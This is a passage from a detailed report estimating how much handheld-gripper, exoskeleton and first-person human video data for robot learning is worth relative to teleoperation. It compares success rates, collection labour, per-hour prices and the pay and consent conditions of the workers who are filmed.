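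Wei and colleagues set out to show that handheld data could replace teleoperation completely in post-training. Their device has a two-fingered gripper worn like a glove, two wide-angle cameras on each hand and a pair of cameras on the head for tracking. The test robot had two arms with the same grippers and hand cameras.

The tasks were wiping a stain, folding a shirt, inserting a remote control into a box and sorting fruit from vegetables. For each of three models, the team post-trained one version on handheld data and another on teleoperation data, then ran 40 trials of each task.

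| Model | Success with handheld data | Success with teleoperation |
|---|---|---|
| StarVLA-QwenPI | 51.3% | 53.8% |
| π0.5 | 77.5% | 74.4% |
| LingBot-VA | 56.9% | 57.5% |

Across all three models, each kind of data produced 297 successes in 480 trials. With that many trials, the true success rates could still differ by about six percentage points in either direction.

Each task had 3,200 handheld demonstrations (10–20 hours) and about 300 teleoperated ones (3–7 hours), so one handheld demonstration was worth about 0.09 of a teleoperated one. An hour of handheld data was worth about 0.30–0.35 of a teleoperated hour, assuming the shortest and longest tasks were the same for both methods. The hourly ratio is higher because each teleoperated demonstration lasted more than three times as long.

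These weights assume that both sets were just large enough, which may be wrong. On the remote-control task, the team also trained π0.5 on different amounts of handheld data:

| Handheld demonstrations | Success |
|---|---|
| 400 | 37.5% |
| 800 | 65.0% |
| 1,600 | 70.0% |
| 3,200 | 85.0% |
| 6,400 | 82.5% |

Teleoperation reached 77.5% on this task. Interpolating between the third and fourth rows suggests that about 2,300 handheld demonstrations would match it, which gives a weight of 0.13 per demonstration, or roughly 0.4–0.5 per hour. This estimate is loose. The weight could be higher, because with 40 trials even the 65% from 800 handheld demonstrations is statistically indistinguishable from 77.5%. It could also be lower, because there is no matching curve showing how teleoperation's success rate changes with the number of demonstrations. If 150 teleoperated demonstrations would have done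 as well as 300, the weight is half as large.

The test conditions favoured teleoperation in one respect, because the team recorded its teleoperated demonstrations in the test scene and all of its handheld ones elsewhere. A buyer whose robots must work in many places may therefore get more from handheld data than these weights suggest. When Chi and colleagues tested the cup task in two new places, a policy trained on handheld data from one laboratory never succeeded, while one trained on the 1,400 demonstrations from 30 locations succeeded in 43 of 60 trials. Teleoperators could collect equally varied data, but they would have to take a robot to every location.

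Datasets that produce equal success can still differ in cost. Simple AI's teleoperation needed a second worker for resets and safety. If one person made each handheld recording, the 3,200 handheld recordings and 300 teleoperated demonstrations took the same labour only if a demonstration took 5.3 times as long to obtain as a recording (3,200 ÷ (300 × 2)). Wei and colleagues say it took "several times" as long. At the ratio from the cup test, about 3.2, the handheld set would have needed 1.7 times as much labour as the teleoperated set.

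Pretraining on 4,000 hours of handheld data also raised StarVLA-QwenPI's average success rate from 51.3% to 69.4% with the same post-training data. On the remote-control task, the pretrained model did better with 800 demonstrations than the original did with 3,200. That saved 2,400 demonstrations, or about 7.5–15 hours, so the pretraining would have to serve hundreds of such tasks before the collection time saved matched the 4,000 hours. The pretraining did raise the final success rate as well, which more task data might not have done. A buyer who starts from a public model may gain less, since π0.5 reached 77.5% without this extra pretraining.

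### Equal demonstrations and equal time

Fang and colleagues trained a policy on either 50 teleoperated or 50 exoskeleton demonstrations. It collected toys successfully 95% of the time with teleoperation data and 90% with exoskeleton data. On a harder task, serving a steak with a spatula, the rates were 70% and 50%. Both results suggest that an exoskeleton demonstration is worth less than a teleoperated one, but neither shows how many more exoskeleton demonstrations would close the gap. When success rates are near 100%, closing even a five-point gap can take much more data. The gap also depended on the policy, with an older one succeeding on the toy task 72.5% of the time with teleoperation data and 57.5% with exoskeleton data.

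When the team gave both methods the same collection time, the exoskeleton data produced the better policy, because collectors recorded enough extra demonstrations to make up for the lower value of each one. This result therefore combines yield with transfer weight. A buyer who used it as the transfer weight, and also lowered the price of an exoskeleton hour because collection is faster, would count the speed twice.

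| Test | What was equal | Transfer weight |
|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, four tasks | Success rate (approximately) | 0.09 per demonstration; 0.30–0.35 per hour |
| Wei and colleagues, remote control | Success rate (interpolated) | 0.13 per demonstration; 0.4–0.5 per hour |
| *FOMI*, force-feedback device | Success rate (interpolated) | 0.25–0.5 per demonstration |
| Fang and colleagues, toys | Number of demonstrations | Probably below 1 per demonstration |
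| Fang and colleagues, fixed time | Collection time | Can't be separated from yield |

The hourly weights from Wei and colleagues are all below the break-even of 0.6, although the uncertainty on the remote-control task extends above it.

The evidence on gloves is harder to convert into teleoperation hours. Pei reports that a model called Liber-0 performed better with 10,000 hours of glove data than with 2 million hours of web video, after identical post-training. An hour of glove data was therefore worth more than 200 hours of web video in that test, but the test didn't include teleoperation. In DexWild, another study Pei cites, policies did worse with a five-to-one ratio of human to robot data than with a two-to-one ratio. If the amount of robot data stayed the same, the extra human data made the policies worse.

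### Where the method fails

**Gripper mismatch.** The parity that Wei and colleagues found applies to a robot with the same gripper as the collector. A buyer with a different gripper must refit the robot or find a device that matches it, such as the one in *RUMI* (2026), designed around a Robotiq gripper. Identical hardware can still produce different data. When Simple AI's teleoperated gripper held nothing, it opened fully by default, while the worn one recorded whatever position the person's hand was in. AirExo-2 works only with two-fingered grippers, so it can't supply data for a robot hand.

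The original UMI gripper has no force sensor. It captures grip strength indirectly, through how much its soft fingers bend as they close on an object, but it doesn't measure how hard the person pushes, for example, a sponge against a plate. *Universal Manipulation Exoskeleton* (2026) addresses this with real-time torque feedback.

Policies also handle contact poorly when their training data includes too few corrections. In the remote-control trials with LingBot-VA, the policy trained on handheld data often made a decisive first grasp but needed several attempts when contact was imperfect. It succeeded in 42.5% of trials, compared with 50% for the policy trained on teleoperation data, a difference of three trials. *HIL-UMI* (2026) argues that Simple AI's device warns collectors about poor recordings but not about situations the current policy handles badly. The method in *HIL-UMI* uses the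 policy to choose what people should record next.

SLAM can lose tracking when the camera sees too little texture or when a hand or large object blocks its view. In tests by Chi and colleagues, the average position error was 6.1 mm for one gripper and 10.1 mm for the distance between two. Without that distance measurement, success at the two-handed task of folding a sweater fell from 70% to 30%. Trossen Robotics, which sells a similar device, describes the SLAM software as the most fragile part of the process.

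*Fast-UMI* (2024) simplifies processing by replacing the software with an off-the-shelf tracking camera, though Wei and colleagues list its error as about 10 mm. Their own head-mounted cameras reduce the error to 3 mm within a typical workspace, but lose track of the hands when the wearer looks away. Over long recordings, the error can grow to centimetres.

Chi and colleagues moved their cup policy to a second model of robot arm without retraining it. It succeeded in 18 of 20 trials, and both failures came from joints reaching their limits. Filtering can remove motions the robot can't perform from the training data, but the buyer has already paid for those recordings. Each robot also needs its own check, so Simple AI's 2% rejection rate in simulated replay applies only to the robot it simulated. *FeasibleCap* (2026) checks motions during recording and guides collectors in real time to stay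 within the robot's limits.

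## Pricing an hour of first-person human video

Filming people requires no robot or special gripper, so recording is cheap. Reported figures for an hour still range from nothing to $100 or more, because some cover only the camera wearer's pay, some the price of raw footage, and others the cost of checked and labelled footage. According to the estimate below, a usable hour of household chores costs about $70 if filmed in Los Angeles and about $20 in India. The matching US estimates were $350 for teleoperation and $210 for a handheld gripper.

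### What the filmed person earns

The staffing firm Instawork pays people in Los Angeles about $80 for roughly two hours of usable video of their chores, according to Jacobs's *Gig workers are getting paid to film their daily chores*. A housewife in Chennai earned 250 rupees for an hour in June 2026, according to Dawn's *Folding clothes, making coffee and sandwich* (2026). News outlets convert that to between just over $2 and $3, and the euro figure in Valori's *Filmare i propri gesti per addestrare i robot* (2026) works out to about $2.60. In China, a woman who films her housework for six hours a day earns 20 yuan ($3) an hour, according to Scroll.

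People filmed at their ordinary jobs get less, because their employer already pays for their time. A Chinese garment factory paid workers an extra 10 yuan ($1.50) an hour to wear a camera, according to 易's 2026 Huxiu article *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人*. The Jakarta firm MyRobin told The Business Times that workers could earn up to $187 a month on top of their salary by recording five to six hours a day (*Why the robot data gold rush is on borrowed time*). Over 22 working days, that maximum works out to $1.40–1.70 an hour.

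In June 2026 the Guardian examined six factories in five Indian states and found that workers received no pay for footage later sold to technology companies. Valori describes a seamstress there who earns about $200 a month and sometimes got a soft drink for wearing the camera. The factories were paid, according to GoodElectronics' *Indian factory workers raise concerns over AI data collection and automation*.

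Local wages explain only some of the differences in hourly rates. The American data firm Micro1 pays a medical student in Nigeria $15 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *Your Daily Life Is Now a Data Product*. In the United States, Shift sends cleaners and cooks to customers free of charge and films them working. The workers earn about $30 an hour, The Free Press reports, and because customers pay nothing, Shift has to cover the full cost of the job from the footage.

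Pay per recorded hour also differs from pay per accepted hour. 易 tried a Chinese platform that offers up to 45 yuan an hour. The base rate was 20 yuan per accepted hour, and the rest was a bonus that depended on the day's total. 易 recorded half an hour of chores such as wiping tables, had just over 20 minutes accepted, and earned less than 10 yuan. Renting the camera cost 19 yuan a day during a promotion and about 39 yuan otherwise, so a collector on the base rate needed one to two accepted hours a day to cover the rent.

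### What raw footage sells for

The price of raw first-person footage fell from about $6–10 an hour to $2–3 within a year, Manish Agarwal of the Indian data firm Humyn Labs told The Business Times. His firm prepares training data, so he has a reason to call raw footage a commodity. But the Indian outlet Inc42 also reported a 30% fall in rates between January and June 2026, according to Valori.

At $2–3 an hour, the footage sells for about what the Chennai housewife earns. A data firm that pays her rate has almost nothing left for recruiting, uploads or checks. The price makes sense only if workers get a small bonus, as in Jakarta, or nothing, as in the six Indian factories.

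Supply has grown quickly. About 4,000 people in 71 countries send Micro1 more than 160,000 hours of video a month, or about 40 hours each (Yang, *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future*). The startup Memories.ai claims more than a million hours in its platform's first month (Shao, 2026, *In the Race for Robot Training Data*). Paying Micro1's Nigerian rate for a million hours would have used up nearly all of the $16 million Memories.ai had raised, so either its contributors earn much less or customers are already covering much of the bill.

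Sellers also compete with free footage. *HubEgo-100K* (Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues, 2026) released 10,124 hours of video of people doing skilled work, under a licence that allows commercial use. It also lists Egocentric-100K, another free collection, which has 100,405 hours of low-resolution video of manual labour.

### From raw hours to usable hours

The founder of Objectways, whose app the Chennai housewife uses, told Yang that only about half of submitted footage is usable. Poor lighting or a blocked view can disqualify a clip, and Jacobs mentions a recording ruined by cooking steam. A collector in Guangzhou told the Singapore newspaper 联合早报, in *一举一动胸中有数 机器人后另有高人*, that ten-odd seconds without clear hand movement may also count as invalid, even if the person is inspecting the work.

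Albert Causo, who runs Hand Plus Robotics in Singapore, is far more sceptical. He told The Business Times that an hour of raw footage may contain five usable minutes or less. At that rate, a buyer would need at least twelve hours of footage to get one usable hour.

| Price of an hour before checks | Cost per usable hour if half is usable | If five minutes are usable |
|---|---|---|
| $2–3 (raw footage, 2026) | $4–6 | $24–36 |
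| $6–10 (raw footage a year earlier) | $12–20 | $72–120 |
| $2.60 (pay in Chennai) | $5 | $31 |

The Los Angeles price doesn't belong in this table because Instawork's $80 is already the price of two usable hours, and halving the yield again would count the same rejections twice. The Chennai row assumes that Objectways pays for rejected footage. If it doesn't, the worker goes unpaid for that footage and the price stays at $2.60.

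Causo's five minutes measure how much of an hour of video is useful for teaching a robot, not how much would pass a quality check. He argues that vision mostly tells a robot where an object is, how to approach it and whether the task is finished, so a robot would learn little from the rest of the hour even if the picture were perfect. The transfer weight already accounts for how much a robot learns from an hour, so dividing the price by both Causo's yield and a measured transfer weight would count the same weakness twice. The estimates below therefore use Objectways' figure.

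### What processing adds

Raw footage contains no robot actions and usually no labels. The Indian Express' *Why workers that are helping teach AI robots their trade are worried* describes reviewers marking hand poses, grasp points, moments of contact and the boundaries between actions frame by frame. Ma and colleagues instead describe filtering, removing duplicates, privacy review and hand-pose estimation as a one-time computing cost that software can automate. Both can be right for different products. Rick Zhuang of Nvidia told Shao that human review is essential when hands move subtly, objects are partly hidden or it is unclear where one action ends.

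In *RoboAtom*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) spent about $100 per hour of video on having people divide recordings into single actions and label them. General AI models did this for $0.05–3.51 an hour, but even the best labelled every step correctly in only 46% of recordings. The team's own software did so in 69% and cost a small fraction of a cent, but it relies on the robot's logged movements and gripper signals, which plain video lacks. All these tests used robot recordings, and first-person human video is probably harder to label because the camera moves with the head.

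Privacy checks take computing time and reduce the amount of usable footage. For *HubEgo-100K*, AI models inspected one frame every two to six seconds for children, other people's faces and private text such as documents or licence plates. The software then cut out the flagged passages with a five-second margin. Two other models checked one frame per second for hands. At least one hand appears in about 95% of the sampled frames in the finished dataset, but that share was calculated from footage left after the cuts, so it doesn't show how much of the recorded footage was kept.

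This estimate covers people filming chores at home. As before, it assumes that supervision and review cost 45% as much as the filmed person and that formatting costs $0.30 per recording. Recordings in *HubEgo-100K* have a median length of 4.9 minutes, so an hour contains about 12. The $5 for hand poses and anonymising is a placeholder, and the phone mount costs too little to matter.

| Line, per usable hour | India | Los Angeles |
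|---|---|---|
| Filmed person | $5 | $40 |
| Supervision and review | $2 | $18 |
| Formatting | $4 | $4 |
| Action labels from an AI model | $4 | $4 |
| Hand poses and anonymising (placeholder) | $5 | $5 |
| **Total** | **about $20** | **about $70** |
| **Total with action labels by hand** | **about $115** | **about $165** |

If teleoperation costs $350 an hour, an hour of Los Angeles video is worth buying on price alone only if it replaces at least 0.2 hours of teleoperation, or almost 0.5 hours if the video is labeled by hand.

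Video made to teach one task costs more per hour. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, one person recorded about 45 minutes of human video per hour of work, or 214 short demonstrations. At $40 an hour, with the same overheads and a quarter of the recordings rejected, a usable hour costs about $190 before any hand-pose estimation or conversion. Nearly half of that is the charge for formatting 285 separate clips. But each demonstration costs about $0.67, compared with $0.97 for the handheld gripper and $2.15 for teleoperation.

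### What processed hours sell for

Public prices are scarce and hard to reconcile. According to 易, robot-free data sells for 100–300 yuan ($15–44) an hour in China, and teleoperation data sells for 500–1,000 yuan. The robot-free category includes data from handheld and other portable devices as well as video. But an anonymous industry expert told Chen, in *Take Ten-Thousand*, that collecting a raw hour costs about 100 yuan and producing a usable one costs 500–700 yuan ($73–102).

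A supplier can't stay in business by selling an hour for 300 yuan if it costs 500 to produce, so the two figures probably describe different products. The Indian estimate above falls within the market range if the labels are automatic and slightly above the expert's range if they are made by hand. That would be consistent with most low-priced hours involving little human work, but neither source specifies how much labelling its price includes. If half the expert's raw footage is usable, the footage accounts for 200 yuan of the cost of each usable hour and processing for the other 300–500.

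The customer can also reject data that the supplier has already approved and paid for. 易 notes that the totals for recorded, approved and customer-accepted hours often differ. If a customer rejects a fifth of the approved hours, each accepted hour costs the supplier 25% more.

Buyers increasingly ask for wrist cameras, which show the moment a hand touches an object, and paired cameras, which help estimate depth. They also ask about gloves that record touch. Agarwal and others told The Business Times that such data is worth more than flat video, but gave no price per hour.

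Collectors' pay roughly indicates the extra recording cost. The data firm Human Archive pays $1–10 an hour, sometimes more, depending on how uncomfortable the equipment is, according to Inc. Russia. In Guangzhou, people who wear a camera helmet and wristbands usually earn 150–180 yuan a day, 联合早报 reports. If they record for six hours, as the collector it interviewed did, they earn 25–30 yuan an hour, 25–50% more than the woman who films her housework. The premium for the finished data could be much larger, since the supplier must also buy the devices and match their signals to the video.

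### Consent, exclusivity and duplicates

Factory footage is cheap partly because companies don't ask the workers for consent. Indian law requires consent to be free, specific and informed, but companies seek it from factory managers instead, according to a think tank that Valori cites. The law's full penalties don't take effect until mid-2027. Giving workers who are unpaid for filming the Chinese factory's bonus of $1.50 an hour would raise the current price of raw footage by at least half. If half the footage is usable, the bonus would add $3 to the cost of a usable hour, which a buyer of processed data could easily afford.

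Factory owners may receive productivity reports as well as money. One data firm wrote such reports from the footage, and Scroll's *How big tech is harnessing the data of Indian factory workers* quotes one that attributed 51% of idle time to socialising. The price of the footage doesn't include the value of these reports to a factory, though the workers bear the burden of being watched.

Ownership also affects the price. A supplier that can sell an hour to three customers needs to recover only a third of its cost from each. Customers who specify the lighting, background and movements may demand exclusive rights, which rule out a second sale, according to EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026). Some sellers apparently resell anyway. A founding member of BergLabs, a video-checking firm, told The Business Times that buyers have become more cautious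 about duplicate datasets sold despite exclusivity agreements. If a tenth of a delivery duplicates footage the buyer already owns, each new hour costs 11% more, not including the expense of finding the duplicates.

### Why varied footage costs more

A production line repeats the same movements with the same parts under the same lights. Michael Cho, whose company Frodobots makes cameras for this kind of filming, says there may be little new left to record after a few days. Similarly, a study of robot demonstrations cited by Amirian and colleagues found that policies coped better with unfamiliar settings as the number of training environments and objects grew, while extra demonstrations in the same environment soon stopped helping.

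Suppose a buyer pays $3 an hour for 100 hours of video from one production line, and only the first 20 hours contain anything new. The buyer has paid $300 for 20 informative hours, or $15 each, and every further hour from that line raises that price.

Varied footage avoids this but needs many more people, who must be recruited, equipped and taught to keep their hands in view. The 12,227 people who filmed *HubEgo-100K* recorded an average of 50 minutes each. If signing up one person cost $20, an invented figure, it would add $24 to each hour of footage. For a factory worker who records 100 hours, the same $20 would add $0.20 an hour.

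Some of Objectways' customers also pay extra for video from homes in the United States, where wages can be three times those in India or Vietnam, because they expect to sell robots in the US first. The company's founder told Yang that Indian and American kitchens, and even their brooms, are very different.

Some buyers still order repetitive footage. Customers of the Guangzhou company may ask for 10–20 hours of a single scene, so collectors tidy a room, mess it up and tidy it again. In an Indian studio, one worker films herself folding the same towel about 90 times a day, in four-minute clips, according to LatestLY's *A Camera on the Forehead for USD 3 an Hour*. She changes the camera angle, but the six hours she records each day show the same person, towel and bed.

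## Measuring how many teleoperation hours human video replaces on one task

Video filmed to teach one task costs about $190 per usable hour before conversion, compared with $350 for teleoperation, so an hour of video must replace at least 0.54 hours of teleoperation to break even. The most complete public test suggests that it replaces about one hour. But that test covered four easy tasks, and its data can also be used to calculate that one unit of video replaces 0.6, 1.0 or 3.3 units of teleoperation, depending on whether the unit is a demonstration, an hour of footage or an hour of labour.

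### The procedure

The aim is to find how much of each source gives the same success rate when everything else stays the same.

1. Choose one robot and one task or set of tasks. Fix the starting model, the number of training steps and the test scenes.
2. Collect several amounts of each source, such as 10, 30, 50 and 100 demonstrations per task. Log the length of the footage, the number of workers and all the time they spend.
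3. Train a separate policy on each amount.
4. Test every policy on the real robot, moving the objects between trials.
5. Plot success against the amount of data and read off the amounts of the two sources that give equal success.

As with the exoskeleton test, comparing sources at a single, equal amount of data can't show how much more of the weaker source would close the gap. Estimating that requires a curve for each source showing how performance changes with the amount of data.

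The number of trials limits how precise the answer can be. When a policy succeeds about half the time, the 95% margin of error is roughly 31 percentage points with 10 trials, 15 with 40, 9 with 112 and 5 with 400.

The choice of training tasks also affects the comparison. In one test by Lee and colleagues, a policy trained on 50 human videos for each of four tasks succeeded 35.7% of the time, compared with 47.3% for a policy trained on teleoperation of the same tasks. This like-for-like comparison favors teleoperation. Adding 50 videos for each of seven other tasks raised the video-trained policy's success on the original four to 57.1%, but that result doesn't show that a video is more useful than a teleoperated demonstration, because the teleoperation policy had no data from other tasks.

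### The procedure applied to RoboTryOn

Lee and colleagues followed most of this procedure to test RoboTryOn, their software for turning human video into robot demonstrations. It picks out frames in which the person's hands are nearly still and repaints the arms as the robot's. A video model fills in the motion between those frames, guided by a skeleton of the person's hand. Another model then labels the resulting video with robot actions.

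The robot was an OpenArm with two arms and two six-joint hands. Its four tasks were to pick up a bottle, doll, box or ball and put it in a container. The team trained the π0.5 model on different amounts of data and tested each resulting policy in 112 trials, 28 per task.

| Demonstrations per task | Teleoperation | Human video | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18.8% | 12.5% | 17.0% |
| 30 | 34.8% | 25.0% | 35.7% |
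| 50 | 47.3% | 35.7% | 50.0% |
| 100 | – | 51.8% | 71.4% |

Fifty teleoperated demonstrations per task gave 47.3%. Human video gave 35.7% with 50 videos per task and 51.8% with 100. By linear interpolation, about 86 videos per task would match the teleoperation result, or about 344 videos across the four tasks, compared with 200 teleoperated demonstrations.

The collection rates from the earlier price estimates convert these counts to hours. Two-person teleoperation produces 38 demonstrations and 14 minutes of footage per person-hour, while filming produces 214 demonstrations and 45 minutes of footage.

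| Unit | Teleoperation needed | Human video needed | Weight of human video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 200 | 344 | 0.6 |
| Hours of footage | 1.23 | 1.21 | 1.0 |
| Clock hours of collecting | 2.63 | 1.61 | 1.6 |
| Person-hours | 5.26 | 1.61 | 3.3 |

All four weights describe the same result. A human video improves the policy less than a teleoperated demonstration, but it lasts 12.6 seconds instead of 22.1, so an hour of footage contains more examples. Filming also wastes less time between recordings and needs one worker instead of two. If one person could run the teleoperation station at the same pace, the weight per person-hour would fall from 3.3 to 1.6.

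The weight in the cost formula is 1.0 because the price per usable hour of footage already accounts for the number of workers and the yield.

The weight changes little at lower success rates. Ten teleoperated demonstrations per task match about 20 videos, and 30 match about 48, so each video replaces about 0.5 demonstrations in the first case and 0.6 in the second.

### How certain the weight is

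Each success rate in the experiment has a margin of error of about six to nine percentage points. Fitting parallel log-odds lines through all seven policies trained on a single source, much as Guo and colleagues did, again gives a weight of 0.59 per demonstration. With only the margin of error in the trials taken into account, the weight could be roughly 0.4 to 0.85 per demonstration, or 0.7–1.5 per hour of footage and 2.3–4.8 per person-hour. Variation between training runs would widen these ranges.

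Even the low end is above the break-even of 0.54 per hour of footage, but that threshold leaves out the cost of conversion.

Combining videos with teleoperated demonstrations worked better than their separate weights predict. If a video is worth 0.59 of a teleoperated demonstration, 50 of each should give about 57% success, but the result was 71.4%. Reaching that with teleoperation alone would take roughly 170 demonstrations per task, if its curve continued that far. Each video added to the 50 teleoperated demonstrations would then be worth more than two additional teleoperated demonstrations. This figure is weak evidence because it extrapolates well beyond the tested amounts, but the effect is in the opposite direction to what Guo and colleagues found when they mixed experienced and inexperienced operators. Lee and colleagues suggest that the videos cover more object positions and more varied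 arm and hand movements than the teleoperation data.

### Costs that person-hours leave out

RoboTryOn replaces some labour with computing. Converting a 15-second demonstration takes 695 seconds on one Nvidia H100 data-centre graphics processor (GPU), or about 46 GPU-hours per hour of footage.

| Stage | Seconds per 15-second demonstration |
|---|---|
| Reconstructing the hands and choosing frames | 134 |
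| Repainting the chosen frames | 173 |
| Generating the video between them | 300 |
| Inferring the actions | 22 |
| Correcting the wrist position | 66 |

The 344 videos that match teleoperation would need about 56 GPU-hours. They save 3.65 person-hours, worth $146 at $40 an hour, so the GPU time would cost more than the wages saved if an H100 costs more than about $2.60 an hour. At Chinese wages of $3.50 an hour, the H100 would have to cost less than $0.23 an hour for the videos to save money. More efficient software could quickly shift the comparison in favor of video, and so could a task that is slow to teleoperate.

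The team also had to train the conversion models on how the robot looks and moves, using 3.79 hours of OpenArm teleoperation and recordings of two other robots. At the team's pace, the OpenArm recordings would take 12–16 person-hours to collect, while video saved only about 0.9 person-hours per task. A buyer starting from scratch would therefore need 13–18 similar tasks to recover the labour of collecting them. A buyer who already has a few hours of teleoperation on that robot can skip this work.

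These recordings included the teleoperated demonstrations of the four test tasks. Although the "human video" policies never trained directly on teleoperation of those tasks, the software that prepared their data did. The weight might be lower for a new task without any teleoperation.

### How conversion changes the value of a video

The team also had 50 human videos for each of seven tasks that had no teleoperated demonstrations in the policy's training data. These tasks included pouring from a bottle, putting an object into an air fryer and moving a box with both hands. The team added the videos for all eleven tasks to the 200 teleoperated demonstrations of the original four and compared three ways of converting the videos.

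| Training data | OpenArm, seven new tasks | RB-Y1, seven new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation of the original four tasks | 3.1% | 1.0% |
| Plus video with the person's arm masked (EgoMimic) | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| Plus video with a rendered robot on top (Masquerade) | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| Plus video converted by RoboTryOn | 73.0% | 46.9% |

The last three rows use the same footage. It was almost useless for these tasks with the masking software, but with RoboTryOn it produced a policy that worked most of the time on the OpenArm. These figures can't be used to calculate a transfer weight, because there is no teleoperation data for the seven tasks to compare them with.

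Much of the difference comes from the action labels. EgoMimic and Masquerade calculate robot actions from the position of the person's hand. Actions calculated this way succeeded in 34.8% of 66 episodes when replayed in a simulated copy of the scene, compared with 69.7% for RoboTryOn's labels. The calculated actions usually brought the robot hand close to the object but didn't produce a secure grip.

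EgoMimic, from 2024, was an early system for training one policy on both human video and teleoperation. It was built to supplement robot demonstrations of a task, so the seven tasks without any are a harsh test. But it also did little for the four tasks with teleoperation data, where success rose from 47.3% to 50.0% on the OpenArm and fell from 69.6% to 63.4% on the RB-Y1. These figures come from a version that Lee and colleagues built for their own robots, and that version may work less well than the original did on the hardware it was designed for.

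The weight also depends on the policy model. With a different model, RLDX-1-Img, the RoboTryOn data raised success on the seven tasks from zero to 40.3%, compared with 73.0% for the original model. On the doll task, which already had teleoperation data, success fell from 100% to 57.1%. A weight measured with one model can therefore be wrong for another, or even have the wrong sign.

### Tests that held time or footage equal

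Other teams have compared human video with teleoperation without measuring a full curve for each. *HumanEgo* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared them at equal collection time, and *EgoLoAF* (Zeng, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared them at equal numbers of video frames. *Traj2Action* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2025) replaced part of a teleoperation set with human demonstrations. The weights below are estimates from these results, and some need large assumptions.

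| Test | Per demonstration | Per hour of footage | Per clock hour of collecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, four pick-and-place tasks | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Wang and colleagues, serving bread | 1.6–1.9 | – | 2.4–2.9 |
| Zeng and colleagues, four humanoid tasks | – | Probably below 1 | – |
| Zhou and colleagues, tomato in a tray | 0.6 at most | 1.5 at most | 2.4 at most |

In **HumanEgo**, a person wears camera glasses, and software describes each scene by the positions of the hands and objects relative to one another. The robot receives the same description, with its gripper in place of the hand. A policy trained on 30 minutes of human video put a croissant on a plate in 95% of trials, while the same policy design trained on 30 minutes of teleoperation succeeded in 65%. Each was tested in 40 trials, so a gap that large is unlikely to be chance.

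When both kinds of data train the HumanEgo policy, about 10–12 minutes of human video match 30 minutes of teleoperation, cutting collection time by a factor of 2.4–2.9. This estimate comes from interpolating between the results for 8 and 30 minutes of human video to find where they reach the 65% that teleoperation scored. The headline factor of 3.75 comes from a comparison in which the teleoperation data trained an older policy design, ACT. In that comparison, 8 minutes of human video scored 57.5% and 30 minutes of teleoperation scored 52.5%, a difference of two successes in 40 trials.

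A human demonstration took about 40 seconds and a teleoperated one about 60. Each human demonstration therefore seems to have been more useful than a teleoperated one, unlike in the RoboTryOn test. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the advantage to the wider range of object positions and movements in their human recordings. Teleoperators could have moved the bread around more, so some of the measured gap reflects how people collected the data rather than which source they used.

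HumanEgo also shows that a policy's success depends heavily on how the human video is processed. On a plant-watering task, a policy trained on raw video succeeded 7.5% of the time. Adding the relative positions of hands and objects raised that to 85%, and the full system reached 95%.

EgoLoAF tested policies on a Unitree G1 humanoid that had to turn, squat and walk as well as handle objects. Policies trained on human video scored an average of 73.1 out of 100, compared with 74.4 for those trained on the same number of teleoperated frames. In this comparison, only the human-video policies received the position of each hand relative to the object as an extra input, so the similar scores alone don't show that an hour of human video can replace almost an hour of teleoperation. A further test also gave the teleoperation policies this input.

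| Average score | Human video | Teleoperation |
|---|---|---|
| Without hand–object positions | 53.2 | 74.4 |
| With hand–object positions | 73.1 | 86.3 |

On equal terms, teleoperation led by 21.2 points without the input and 13.2 points with it. An hour of human footage was therefore probably worth less than an hour of teleoperation, but we can't tell how much less without results for different amounts of data.

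Human video still took far less labour to collect. Teleoperation took 2.3 to 8 times as many person-hours for the same number of frames, depending on the task, and Zeng and colleagues report an average efficiency gain of 4.03 times for human video. The eightfold figure is from a task where the robot walks to a cabinet and someone has to return it to the start after every attempt. Across the other three tasks combined, teleoperation took 2.7 times as much labour. If the average of 4.03 holds, human video takes less labour for the same training benefit as long as each frame is at least a quarter as useful as a teleoperated one.

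Traj2Action (Zhou et al.) trained a robot arm to put a tomato in the tray named in the instruction. The arm succeeded 60% of the time both with 408 teleoperated demonstrations and with a mix of 270 teleoperated and 240 human demonstrations. The mix took 162 minutes to collect instead of 202. If the 240 human demonstrations made up for the 138 fewer teleoperated ones, each replaced about 0.58 of a teleoperated demonstration.

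However, there is no result for the 270 teleoperated demonstrations alone. They might have given a 60% success rate, in which case the human data replaced no teleoperation. The other results don't rule this out. The robot succeeded in 29, 30 and 31 of 50 trials with 120, 240 and 635 human demonstrations respectively, and differences that small could easily be chance.

The same experiments also show the effect of the human data separately from that of the method. Adding human demonstrations directly to the basic π0 model raised success on the tomato task from 50% to 52%. Adding a component that plans the path of the hand or gripper raised success to 60% without human data and to 76% with it. Comparing 76% with 50% would wrongly attribute to the human data ten points that came from the new component.

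In a smaller test, *EasyMimic* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) used a game controller to drive a robot arm in a setup that cost under $300. Collecting 20 teleoperated demonstrations of stacking blocks took 40 minutes, while recording 100 human videos took 15 minutes. Better teleoperation equipment would probably have narrowed this gap considerably. Across four tasks, with only ten trials each, training on both sources gave an average score of 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.51 for 20 teleoperated demonstrations alone.

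### Faster motion and less idle time

People work faster with their own hands than through a robot, and they lose less time between attempts. In Zhou and colleagues' data, a human demonstration took 5.1 seconds to record and 1.7 seconds to reset, while a teleoperated one took 18.0 and 16.6 seconds. Human demonstrations were about 3.5 times as fast to record and ten times as fast to reset. The operators steered the arm with a space mouse, which Chi and colleagues also found slow.

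Recording demonstrations faster raises the weight of an hour of footage because the hour contains more of them. Faster resets raise the yield and lower the price, but don't change that weight.

Movement speed explains only part of the difference in demonstration length. In the RoboTryOn data, people moved about 1.25 times as fast as the teleoperated robot, but the teleoperated demonstrations lasted 1.75 times as long. Pauses and less direct movements during teleoperation probably explain much of the rest. Wang and colleagues also measured less idle time and smoother motion in their human recordings.

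Policies copy the speed of their training data, and faster data can make them less reliable. After training on teleoperation alone, the OpenArm took 14.2 seconds to place an object. Adding human video at its original speed cut that to 11.9 seconds. Slowing the converted videos to the speed of teleoperation raised the time to 13.8 seconds, but it also raised success on the four original tasks from 75.9% to 85.7%. With the videos at twice the speed of teleoperation, the robot needed only 7.4 seconds but succeeded just 57.1% of the time. The best video speed for a buyer may therefore depend on whether they need a fast robot or a reliable one.

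### Why the weights may not hold elsewhere

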